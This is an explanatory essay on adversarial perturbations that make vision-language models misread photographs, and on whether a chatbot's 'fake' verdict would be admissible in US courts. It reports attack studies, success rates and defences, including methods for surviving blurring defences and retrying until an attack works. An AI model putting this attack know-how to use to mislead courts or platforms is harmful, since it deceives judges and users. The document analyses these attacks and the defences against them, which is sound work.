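Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even alterations with budgets of 4/255 or 8/255 tend to leave visible traces, which are easier to notice in high-resolution pictures. At 8/255, the change is barely noticeable in some of their pictures and more apparent in others. They did nothing to hide the traces except limit the budget, so a more careful attacker could probably make them fainter.

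The budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value, so it is a rough guide to what people notice. A change of 8 levels is much easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel. The attacks also use much of the budget. Nie and colleagues measured that their attack changed each value by an average of about 5.7 levels when the limit was 8, and about 9.4 when it was 16.

Smaller budgets make attacks much less effective. At 4/255, the celebrity attacks almost never got a model to name the chosen person. But some tasks need less. Zhang and colleagues used the same budget to make an Apple Watch resemble a toy watch made of candy, and at least most of the six models then recommended a cheaper Samsung watch instead. (The text says most of them did, and a caption says all.)

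Text in a picture also makes the attack harder, probably because models are good at reading. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a news article and left the words alone, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked, except when they asked what the article said about the person, which directed the model to the text. They needed a budget of 32/255 to disguise the acne drug, whose name is printed on the box. That budget lets a value of 120 change to anything from 88 to 152, which is much easier to notice. A truck with a company's name in large letters on its side might be harder to disguise than an unmarked one.

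A long answer can expose the attack. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of Tylenol, a common pain reliever, to match the acne drug and asked Grok whether the pictured drug was safe during pregnancy. Grok's answer was no, and its explanation named the acne drug, which an attentive reader would notice. When the researchers asked for a single sentence, the answer contained only the wrong verdict.

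Models can sometimes identify the altered picture when asked. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a picture of a woman next to a copy altered to match a man. Claude described two people of different genders, and Grok and ChatGPT made similar mistakes. But when the researchers asked which picture someone had manipulated, all three models chose the right one and pointed to visible noise.

This result offers limited reassurance because the question stated that one of the two pictures was altered, and the models had the original for comparison. Someone who asks a chatbot about a photograph usually has only one copy and no reason to mention tampering. The models also failed to identify the altered picture as a copy of the original, even though they had detected the alteration.

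### Larger tests

The larger studies give better estimates of how often attacks work, but they measure something different. Nie and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, each to match a different picture. One AI model described both the altered photograph and the picture it was meant to match, and another scored how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack.

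This standard is fairly loose, because two descriptions can share a subject and still differ in important details. But it doesn't seem to produce many successes by chance, since an older attack that Nie and colleagues also tested succeeded only 0.6% of the time on ten leading commercial models.

They also measured how success depends on the budget:

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
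| GPT 5.4 | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.0% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.0% | 67.0% | 79.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Most of the high success rates in recent papers come from attacks allowed to change each pixel's color values by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, twice the limit Zhang and colleagues used for the historical photographs. A lawyer who reads that an attack works 80% of the time should therefore ask how visible the changes were.

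The same study also tested specific questions about pictures, this time including unaltered ones for comparison. The six models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1% after the attack. The study also tested yes-or-no verdicts on whether pictures contained unsafe content, such as violence. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before they were altered and 9.1% afterward. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. These verdicts resemble a fact-check more than a description does, because the model has to classify the picture and the answer is either right or wrong.

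Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help. When GPT-5.5 answered immediately, the attack worked 64% of the time, and when it reasoned at length, the attack worked 70% of the time. More reasoning can't restore information that the encoder has lost, and it can lead the model to describe the wrong picture in more detail.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports even higher success rates. Attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded up to 97% of the time when the attackers could send the model test questions beforehand, and up to 93% without such questions. These are the best results, not averages.

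These studies made models misreport the whole subject of a picture, for example by describing a market. None tested the kind of change that would matter most in a dispute over the crash photograph, which would make a model report that the truck stopped behind the line but describe everything else correctly. Such a change would have to be much more precise. Jia and colleagues also used much smaller pictures, with about 50,000 pixels (224 by 224), compared with 12 million in the bystander's photograph.

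### Are newer models harder to fool?

Companies have replaced most of the models in the May 2026 study. Jia and colleagues tested several newer ones in August, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each and a budget of 16/255. These results can be compared with the team's results for earlier models from the same companies.

| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6, three versions: 55.7% to 61.4% |
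| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models resisted the alterations somewhat better than their older ones, and Google's did slightly worse. Even the most resistant of the five newer models misreported more than half of the pictures. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found that OpenAI's models had improved, with small models from the GPT-5 series harder to fool than small GPT-4.1 models.

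Attack methods are also improving, and recently faster than the models' resistance. On the ten leading commercial models that Nie and colleagues tested, four methods published in 2025 succeeded between 0.6% and 44.0% of the time, while three from 2026 succeeded between 64.6% and 77.1%. Testing a model with the previous year's attacks can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published tests of these attacks on GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The pattern so far suggests that these models are vulnerable to some degree, but even an expert could only guess how often the attacks would succeed.

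### Has anyone used these attacks outside research?

None of these studies documents anyone using such a picture to deceive the public or a court. Zhang and colleagues discuss attacks "in the wild" only as a possibility. They write that adversarial examples have mostly remained a theoretical curiosity for more than a decade, partly because attackers usually had easier ways to get the same result. Attackers still have easier ways to get a wrong answer from many fact-checks. Grok misidentified unaltered photographs of hungry children in Gaza, so someone who wanted to discredit them didn't have to change them.

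But the attacks do work on products people use. Zhang and colleagues fooled the version of Grok that answers questions on X, and they got OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, to recommend a watch made of candy. They reported the problem to xAI, which runs Grok, in February 2026 and received no response.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack produces a picture that looks ordinary and an answer that looks like any other chatbot mistake. To discover the attack, someone would have to suspect it and compare the file with an untouched original, which most people who see a picture online don't have.

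## Would an AI reading of an image pass the courts' tests?

The crash photograph would pass easily because the bystander can vouch for it. The AI reading of it as fake would probably pass as a genuine printout of a model's answer, but a judge who applied Rule 702 or draft Rule 707 should exclude it. Published tests give some idea of the better models' accuracy on ordinary pictures, but those results don't apply to a picture that someone prepared to fool the model. The trucking company can't rule out that someone did this because it has only the lawyers' copy.

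### Is the photograph authentic?

The photograph can still be admitted, because the bystander will testify that she took it and that it shows the intersection as she saw it. The model's output doesn't change the judge's task under Rule 901(a), which is to decide whether a reasonable jury could believe her. The driver's lawyer should still offer the file from her phone instead of the altered copy, to avoid a dispute over the alterations.

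The photograph would probably be admitted even in New York, whose highest court was strict about the videos in *Matter of M.S.* According to amNewYork's *Child abuse ruling splits state high court*, the judges cited an earlier case that accepts testimony from a witness to the event, the person who operated the equipment, or an expert. The bystander is both a witness and the operator. The videos in *M.S.* had no such person. The lawyer Richard Weber (2026), in *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence in the Age*, recounts that the FBI found them on the computer of a man who said he had hacked into security cameras. He had taken the videos about two and a half years earlier.

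### Is the printout really the model's output?

The trucking company has to show that the printout is the answer a particular model gave about this photograph. Testimony from the paralegal who uploaded the picture is ordinarily enough. A screenshot without a witness is much weaker evidence, since anyone can edit a false answer into it.

Even an honest screenshot can leave out information the court needs, such as the question the AI was asked. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of a headline about a billionaire's death so that it would match a photograph of Elon Musk. Grok rejected the rumor of a death, but when asked only who the person was, it named Musk. Anyone who read that answer next to the headline would think Musk had died, although Grok never said so.

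The model examined the lawyers' copy. If the driver offers the file from the phone as evidence, the model's reading is of a different file. A hash value of the uploaded file would show the mismatch, but chatbot screenshots don't normally include one.

A party who uses AI to make his own exhibit may have more trouble. Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected a translated text message after a trial on contract claims. The judge found that nobody could authenticate the translation, because the translator had relied on AI and had sent the message himself.

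The printout should pass if the paralegal kept the question, the full answer, the model's version and the uploaded file.

### Does the model produce accurate results?

If no expert testifies in federal court today, the only accuracy test the trucking company has to meet may be Rule 901(b)(9), which requires enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the system "produces an accurate result". In her testimony in the January 29 volume of *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026), published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Andrea Roth lists a ChatGPT answer and a fitness tracker's reading among the outputs that can be admitted without an expert. She knew of no case that requires a judge to apply *Daubert* when no expert relies on the software.

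Whether the company has that evidence depends on what counts as the system. If the system is GPT-5.1 answering one kind of question about unaltered files, the test by Tan and colleagues helps the company, because it included damaged cars and the model called none of the 200 real photographs fake. A company using Claude Opus 4.8 would have a harder time, because that model called about two-thirds of real portraits fake in the test by Kim and colleagues.

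The published error rates don't describe a chatbot that answers questions about whatever file somebody uploads. Some of those files may come from attackers, and nobody has measured how many.

A model with good test results would probably meet the low threshold anyway, at least until the driver showed that someone had altered the file. But meeting that threshold would not be enough under draft Rule 707. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules wrote in its draft note that satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) "does not suffice for admissibility".

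### What have courts done with chatbots' answers?

Thomas Allman, a retired general counsel of the chemical company BASF, searched the case law in January 2026 for anyone who had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. He found none, according to his testimony for the January 15 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The group Lawyers for Civil Justice reported the same result, but such searches miss rulings made without a written opinion.

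Most existing rulings involve experts who used AI. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York man accused his aunt of mismanaging his trust by holding on to a house in the Bahamas. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the money would have earned in an index fund and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check the figures. Ranson couldn't remember what he had asked Copilot, and he couldn't explain how it worked or what sources it had used.

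In *Matter of Weber*, Judge Schopf (2024) tried Copilot himself. On three court computers, he asked it what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. It answered $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He wrote that the fact that the answers varied at all called Copilot's reliability into question.

The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, and Schopf didn't give a correct figure to compare them with, so his experiment showed that Copilot was inconsistent but not how wrong it was. He had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons, including a starting date more than three years too early. But he also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing. He contrasted Copilot with a DNA program that New York's highest court had approved after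 a full hearing, in which experts explained the mathematics and the peer-reviewed research.

Asking Gemini 3 Pro the same question repeatedly would not have revealed that a picture had been altered. It called the eight altered historical photographs fake in all 40 answers, so a judge who ran the same experiment would have found its answers consistent.

The comment from Lawyers for Civil Justice, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published, lists several more rulings:

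- In the bankruptcy of the Celsius Network, the court excluded an expert report that AI had generated.
- In a case about a data breach at Marriott, the court excluded an expert's "data analysis" that consisted of clicking "Go" on a set of algorithms.
- In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, the court excluded a paragraph of an expert's report because it contained a citation that AI had invented.

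None of these cases involved a chatbot's assessment of a photograph. *State v. Puloka*, the Washington murder case, is closer, but the defense there offered an AI-enhanced video that jurors could at least compare with the original.

### Rule 702 and draft Rule 707, factor by factor

Rule 702 would apply if an expert presented the reading, and draft Rule 707 would apply if the paralegal did. Both rules have the same reliability requirements, so one analysis covers both. The table combines the *Daubert* factors with the considerations in the draft note.

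| What a judge would consider | What the trucking company could show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative training data | Very little, because AI companies guard their training data | Fails |
| Validation in similar circumstances | Tests on real and fully generated pictures, but little or nothing on edited crash photographs | Partly passes |
| Records and reproducibility | The saved chat, and a repeat of the question if the developer still offers that version | Depends on what the paralegal kept |
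| Independent evaluation and access | Studies by outside researchers, and access that anyone can buy | Passes |
| How and why the system works | The model's stated reasons, which may not be the real cause of its answer | Fails |
| Error rate | Published rates for some models on unaltered pictures | Passes only if nobody altered the file |
| Standards for use | No routine like the one for breath-alcohol machines | Fails |
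| Acceptance by specialists | Little sign of it among forensic image examiners | Probably fails |

Chatbots are easier to evaluate independently than some forensic software. Roth testified that some developers refuse to sell licenses to independent researchers or insist on a veto over publishing the results. Anyone can test a commercial chatbot, although the version in the app may differ from the one researchers tested.

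AI readings do worse on standards. William Carlucci, a lawyer who submitted an outline to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, noted that AI tools can adapt to a user's earlier inputs. A paralegal who had spent a week asking a chatbot about faked accident pictures could get a different answer than a judge with a new account would. The draft note also warns about "function creep", or using a system for something its makers never intended, and general-purpose chatbots were not made for forensic work.

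Resch reports that in *Puloka* the prosecution's expert cited warnings from SWGDE, the forensic working group, against using AI enhancement tools in casework. Judging whether a picture is genuine is a different use of AI, but a court would probably look to the same group of specialists to decide whether that use is accepted.

Failing one test in the table would not necessarily keep an AI reading out of court. Under the draft note, proof of a low error rate could make up for nobody being able to explain the answer. The fourth requirement of both rules, that the method was reliably applied to the facts of this case, is harder to meet. To rely on an error rate from a study, the company has to show that this picture is like those in the study. Researchers supplied all of those pictures and had not altered them to fool the model.

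The AI reading fails the courts' tests as the company offers it, through a paralegal and with a file of uncertain history. An expert who ran a well-tested model on the phone's own file, and who could produce the records, would have a real chance of meeting them.

### When someone chooses the picture

**A model's error rate doesn't apply to a picture that someone chose because the model gets it wrong.**

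Suppose a developer builds a defense that stops 95% of attempts to fool its model. An attacker prepares 20 altered versions of the crash photograph and tries each one from a private account. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. He throws away the failures and submits the version that worked. The court sees one picture and one confident answer, and an expert can truthfully testify that the model resists 95% of attacks.

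A better defense helps only if the attacker has to limit his attempts. If the defense stops 99% of attempts, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and an 87% chance in 200.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because if the defense works on one version of a photograph, it may well work on similar versions. In the extreme case, where it stops either all versions or none, the chance of success stays at 5% no matter how often he tries. The true figure for 20 attempts should lie between 5% and 64%.

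A lawyer could also get the answer he wants without altering the picture. If 20 models each have a 5% chance of calling a real photograph fake, asking all of them gives him the same 64% chance that at least one will call it fake, again assuming independence. He might not think of this as cheating, because people ordinarily try a few chatbots and print the answer that agrees with them.

### How often would a "fake" verdict be right?

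A second example, also with invented figures, shows how perturbed images affect a model's verdicts in general. Suppose courts see 1,000 disputed images, of which 10% are fake, and a model flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine images. Then someone perturbs half of the genuine images, and the model flags 67.5% of those, the rate at which GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick called the altered historical photographs fake.

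| | No perturbed images | Half the genuine images perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Genuine images flagged, out of 900 | 45 | About 326 |
| Share of "fake" verdicts that are right | 67% | 22% |

The 326 consists of 67.5% of the 450 perturbed images, or about 304, and 5% of the other 450, or about 22.

Odds make the effect easier to apply to a single case. Before anyone consults the model, the odds that a disputed image is fake are 1 to 9. Without an attack, the model is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine image (90% against 5%), so a "fake" verdict raises the odds to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. If half the genuine images are perturbed, the model is only about 2.5 times as likely to flag a fake. If the court knows that someone has perturbed the disputed image in the same way, the model is only about 1.3 times as likely to flag it if it is fake as if it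 is genuine (90% against 67.5%), which makes the verdict nearly worthless.

It is very unlikely that anyone will perturb half of all genuine images in litigation, and the 67.5% comes from only eight photographs. But even if someone perturbed only 8% of the genuine images, or 72 of the 900, the model would flag about 90 genuine images along with the 90 fakes, so a "fake" verdict would be right about half the time.

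### The gap in draft Rule 901(c)

Draft Rule 901(c) is meant for fake pictures that someone passes off as real. In the crash case, the AI gave a false reading of a real scene, so the draft gives the driver no way to challenge the reading. Generative AI wrote the text on the printout, but the printout is not a fabrication, because the trucking company correctly presents it as a model's answer.

The altered copy probably falls outside the draft as well. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules defines generative AI as a system that imitates the characteristics of its input data to create synthetic content. An attacker computes a perturbation with image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers and don't generate pictures. The committee has asked for advice on whether the rule should cover all AI. A broader rule might cover the altered copy, but the judge would still ask whether the picture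 is authentic, and the copy shows the intersection as it was.

Grossman (2025) separates acknowledged AI output from alleged deepfakes. The crash case involves both, because the company offers an acknowledged AI reading as proof that the photograph is a deepfake. A judge who treats the case only as a deepfake dispute may examine the photograph closely and never test the AI reading.

The draft could even help keep a genuine photograph from the jury if a chatbot gave a false answer about an altered copy. To trigger the higher standard, the trucking company would need evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated the picture. Neither the draft nor its note addresses whether a chatbot's verdict is enough. If a judge accepted the verdict, the driver would have to prove that the photograph is more likely than not authentic, and the bystander's testimony would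 not ordinarily be enough.

A judge could avoid this by requiring the reading to pass the reliability test before it counts as evidence of fabrication, but she wouldn't have to, since the evidence rules mostly don't bind judges on preliminary questions. According to internetcases' *Posts tagged with "AI"*, the Iowa Supreme Court has held that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake is not enough to keep it out. A chatbot's printout is stronger support than a bare suggestion, but perhaps only slightly.

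### Who could discover the alteration?

The driver's side has the best chance, because the bystander still has her phone. An examiner could compare the hash values of her file and the copy given to the model, then subtract one picture from the other. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, so the examiner should also run both files through the same model several times. If the model consistently labels the phone's file genuine and the copy fake, something in the copy is causing the result.

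But a lawyer who has never heard of adversarial perturbations is unlikely to raise this. They will probably tell the jury that chatbots make mistakes, which is true but much less convincing.

The trucking company is in a worse position to find the alteration and has little reason to look, because the answer suits it. Its lawyer may honestly not know that anyone altered the file. The judge and jury can't see the change, and asking a witness whether the picture looks altered wouldn't help. amNewYork reports that in *Matter of M.S.*, an FBI agent said "no" when asked about signs of tampering, but the court gave his answer little weight because he was not an expert in detecting it.

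If the bystander had lost her phone and kept no other copy, perhaps nobody could have proved the alteration. Even if an examiner had found the alteration, half a dozen people might have handled the file.

The attacker's failed attempts might be saved in his chatbot account, but it isn't clear that the other side could get them. The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* describes two rulings from February 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York court held that documents a defendant had made with a public AI tool were not protected from disclosure, but a Michigan court protected the ChatGPT exchanges of a woman who was representing herself in a civil case.

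The burden of proof therefore matters. Under Rule 702 or draft Rule 707, the company must show that the reading is reliable, so uncertainty about the file counts against it. If the judge admits the reading and leaves the doubts to the jury, the driver has to find the alteration. The subpostmasters prosecuted over Horizon's figures were in much the same position.

### The case for admitting the reading

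Courts accept plenty of evidence from sources that people can deceive. Doctors and handwriting experts testify even though some patients fake symptoms and some forgers fool the experts. Police also use face recognition software despite its errors.

The comparison with face recognition is weaker than it sounds. In a comment published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) distinguishes between using a face recognition search as a lead and using it as proof. The software returns a list of possible matches, sometimes hundreds, and at most one can be right. The ACLU knew of no case in which such results had survived a challenge when the government offered them through an expert. It cited *State v. Archambault* (2024), in which a Minnesota trial court excluded such results as unreliable. The ACLU is not a neutral observer, because it campaigns against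 this technology.

Its comment also shows why a court should ask where an accuracy figure comes from. ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, advertises 97% accuracy, but the company counts every alert as correct unless a police customer reports an error. Chicago's inspector general found that 90.9% of alerts there led police to no gun-related incident. That finding is hard to reconcile with the advertised figure, though it doesn't prove that 90.9% of alerts were false, since a person can fire a gun and leave before police arrive.

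Human experts are a better comparison. A party can consult several and call only the one who agrees, which is similar to showing one result out of 20. But experts are expensive, and the one who testifies has to defend her reasons under cross-examination. If she missed signs that a signature was forged, another expert can examine it and point them out. When a perturbation causes a VLM to misread a picture, the opposing expert may see nothing wrong with the picture, and the model's stated reasons don't include the real cause.

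A second argument is that tampering affects only the weight of evidence. That is still the usual rule for pictures, as a recent federal case shows. The prosecution of Bailey and Theodora Belt relied on home security footage that had gaps of up to 22 minutes and did not show the victim being run over. The defense claimed a relative had deleted parts of it. According to HaystackID's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes*, a divided panel of the federal appeals court found that the video met the "low bar" for authentication.

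On July 14, 2026, the full Eighth Circuit refused to rehear *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*. A judge who wanted a rehearing wrote that the gaps went "to more than merely the weight" and that AI is a reason to be stricter. New York's highest court went further in *Matter of M.S.* Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments* notes that the court reversed an intermediate court, which had treated doubts about the videos as a matter of weight.

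So the rule is being questioned somewhat, even for pictures. It doesn't help the AI reading anyway, because it governs authentication, and the judge has to decide whether the reading is reliable before the jury weighs it.

The third argument, that an expert may use a VLM as one tool among several, just as she uses a calculator or a search engine, is more persuasive. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a 2025 product liability case in New York, a federal court allowed an expert's report although he had used ChatGPT to confirm his opinion. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) discusses the ruling. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, similarly argues that *Matter of Weber* needed no special rule for AI, only a reminder that experts have to "show their work".

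That seems right as long as the expert's conclusion would stand without the model. An examiner might ask a VLM to list anything odd in the crash photograph, check the shadow it mentions, and then testify about the shadow. If the model was wrong, she will find out when she checks. But if she has no evidence of her own and reports that the model labeled the photograph fake, she is only passing on its answer, and the model has to meet Rule 702's requirements for her testimony to be admitted. Even using the model as "confirmation" deserves some suspicion, because jurors may hear it as a second opinion from an independent expert.

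Finally, no rule demands perfection. Rule 702 requires that a method is more likely than not reliable, and courts accept methods with known errors, such as breath tests. (This doesn't mean that a method passes if its answers are right more than half the time. The judge has to be persuaded that the method is reliable, and the rules set no minimum accuracy.)

On this basis, there is a respectable case for admitting some models' verdicts. GPT-5.1, for example, caught about 32% of the generated evidence pictures with no false alarms. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 2%, in a set of 100 fakes and 900 genuine images it would flag about 32 fakes and 18 genuine images, so 64% of its "fake" verdicts would be right. At a rate of 0.5%, about 88% would be right. A judge could reasonably admit such a verdict through an expert, provided the dispute was about a fully generated picture and the file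 came straight from the phone. In the crash case, a model with these results would very probably have called the bystander's own file genuine.

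## What safeguards would an AI reading need, in court and on a social platform?

An AI reading is safest when the model gets the camera's original file, with records showing that nobody has changed it. Technical defences make attacks harder, and some from 2026 help a lot, but researchers have yet to show that any of them reliably stops a well-informed attacker who can change every pixel value by 8 levels. A court can partly compensate for this weakness by controlling how a party questions the model. A social platform has much less control because both the questions and the pictures come from strangers.

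| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting only files with an unbroken record from capture | Changes after capture | Staged scenes, photographs of a screen, and the model's ordinary mistakes | Excludes most photographs |
| Having people describe the image independently | Wrong descriptions of visible things | Wrong verdicts on whether a picture is genuine | Staff time |
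| Making the model describe the image before its verdict | Attacks that substitute an obviously different subject | Attacks that leave the description plausible | Longer answers, and someone to read them |
| Asking several models | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that models share | More pictures without a clear verdict |
| Blurring, shifting or recompressing the image first | Many attacks by people who don't expect it | Attacks designed to survive it | Some fine detail |
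| Training the model on attacked images | Weaker attacks | Stronger or unfamiliar attacks | Worse answers about ordinary pictures |
| Certified defences | Every change up to a proven size | Larger changes, including those in the known attacks | Up to thousands of extra runs per image |

### Checking the file and the answer

Checking the file works however clever the attack is, because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets the picture. In the crash case, a hash from the bystander's phone would expose the altered copy. Zhang and colleagues also see promise in cryptographic checks that tie an image to the phone or camera that took it, though they call this solution hypothetical. Most photographs offered in court have no such record, so requiring one would exclude many genuine photographs. An attacker could also get around the requirement by displaying an altered picture on a monitor and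 photographing it. Screenshots of the altered pictures in the study still misled reverse image searches, but photographing a monitor would distort a picture more, so the attack might no longer work.

People can catch an attack that makes a model misdescribe something visible. Zhang and colleagues altered ten explicit pictures to match toys, and two commercial nudity detectors rated the altered versions harmless with an average confidence above 90%, though anyone looking at them would have seen that they were explicit. In court, two people could write down what the crash photograph shows before they read the model's answer. If they describe a truck and the model describes a street market, the model has misread the picture. They can't check a verdict of "fake" this way, because a good fake would also show a truck at an intersection. In the test by Tan and colleagues, untrained adults called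 more than a third of the real photographs fake.

The model's description can reveal an attack too. When Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of worn-out, brandless shoes to match Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended them over a new pair and mentioned their "Air Jordan styling". A buyer could see that the shoes weren't Air Jordans. The study therefore suggests encouraging models to explain their reasoning, but it gives only examples, not a detection rate. Someone has to read the description, and the attacker must not control the question, since a request for a one-sentence answer can hide the clue. A careful attacker would also choose a target close to the real scene. If he altered the crash photograph to match a computer-generated picture of a similar crash, the model might describe every vehicle correctly and still call the photograph fake.

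Asking more models is a limited safeguard because most of them can make the same mistake. Five models called the acne drug safe during pregnancy in all 25 of their answers, and only the sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognized the drug. A majority vote would have given the dangerous answer. Requiring all six to agree would have caught the error, but it would also leave more genuine pictures without a verdict.

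Accepting only a model's confident answers doesn't solve the problem either. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, altered pictures within a budget of 8/255 so that four open models gave the same answers as before, but with lower confidence scores for correct answers and higher scores for wrong ones. In the worst case, a filter that normally let through 10% of wrong answers let through 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The researchers had full access to the models, so the result may not carry over to ChatGPT or Gemini.

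In another test, taking the confidence score from a separate model worked when the attacker had no access to that model, worked less well when they could query it, and failed completely when they had a full copy. A checking model is therefore most useful if the attacker has had no chance to practice on it.

### Changing the image before the model sees it

An image encoder typically cuts a picture into square patches and converts each patch into numbers. In LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, each patch is 14 pixels wide. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, found that attacks depend on how the pixels line up with these patches. When they shifted an attacked picture by three pixels, wrapping the pixels pushed off one edge around to the opposite edge, the model answered correctly again. When they shifted it by 14 pixels, the model still answered incorrectly, because every pixel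 kept its position within a patch.

Their defence lightly blurs each picture and then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a random amount. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls such methods training-free because they leave the model unchanged. The table shows how often three models correctly answered questions about text in pictures, with an attack budget of 4/255.

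| Model | Unaltered, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Unaltered, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.6% | 10.9% | 42.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.1% | 4.4% | 56.2% | 66.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 76.5% | 18.3% | 67.2% | 74.9% |

The defence recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced accuracy only slightly on unaltered pictures. A compression method that discards fine detail, much as JPEG does, did worse. It raised LLaVA's score under attack to 29.0% but cut its score on unaltered pictures to 35.7%. Larger changes to the pictures also weakened the new defence. LLaVA answered 34.3% of the questions correctly at 16/255 and 24.2% at 32/255.

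The attacker in these tests didn't know about the defence. When Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who did, he could compute changes that worked on average across many random blurs and shifts. These changes partly defeated the defence, although the model still did better than with no protection. Attackers who target commercial models already use similar methods. Zhang and colleagues randomly varied their pictures while computing the changes, and *VALD* (2026), which proposes a detector, notes that one common attack includes cropping to get past ordinary defences.

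Courts have another reason for caution, because Chen and colleagues tested captions and answers to questions about content, not verdicts on whether pictures are genuine. The traces that distinguish a generated or edited picture from a real one are often faint, and blurring a picture to remove an attack may remove them too.

### Training models on attacked images

A developer can attack its own model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. This makes the model harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered pictures. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the original LLaVA-1.5 with a version whose encoder had this training. At 16/255, one attack made the original give the attacker's description 93% of the time and the trained version 16%. Another attack still succeeded 37% of the time against the trained version. The trained version described 76%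 of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 92% for the original.

This training harms a model's ability to read text more. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a version of LLaVA trained this way correctly answered only 25.3% of the questions about text in unaltered pictures, about half the original's score, and 14.9% under attack. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) found the same kind of loss across 16 sets of pictures, and the loss grew with the size of the changes used in training. A model that can't read a street sign or the name on a truck is of little use in a dispute about a crash, even if it resists attacks well.

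### What a certified defence guarantees

A *certified defence* includes a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The main method is *randomized smoothing*. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed its best-known form in 2019. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on each one and reports the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the picture barely affects the noisy copies as a whole, so it can't change the count of answers much.

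The guaranteed distance, or radius, is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.99 becomes about 2.33 and 0.01 becomes about −2.33. With σ = 1, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, the radius is half the difference between those two values, or about 2.3.

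To compare an attack with this radius, one squares the change to every value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. For a change of 8/255 at each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture, the length is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 12.2$$

That is more than five times the guaranteed radius of 2.3, which covers a change of only about 1.5 levels at every value. Even the average change of 5.7 levels in the attack by Nie and colleagues would have a length of at least 8.7 in a picture this size.

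Running more copies won't close the gap. Even if the model gave the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies, one could be 99.9% sure only that *p*<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2. Stronger noise would extend the radius, but at σ = 1 the typical noise is already as large as the difference between black and white, so little of the picture remains for the model to read.

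The proof doesn't cover attacks outside the radius, though they may still fail. Inside the radius, the proof shows that the model's answer would stay the same, but that answer may have been wrong for the original photograph.

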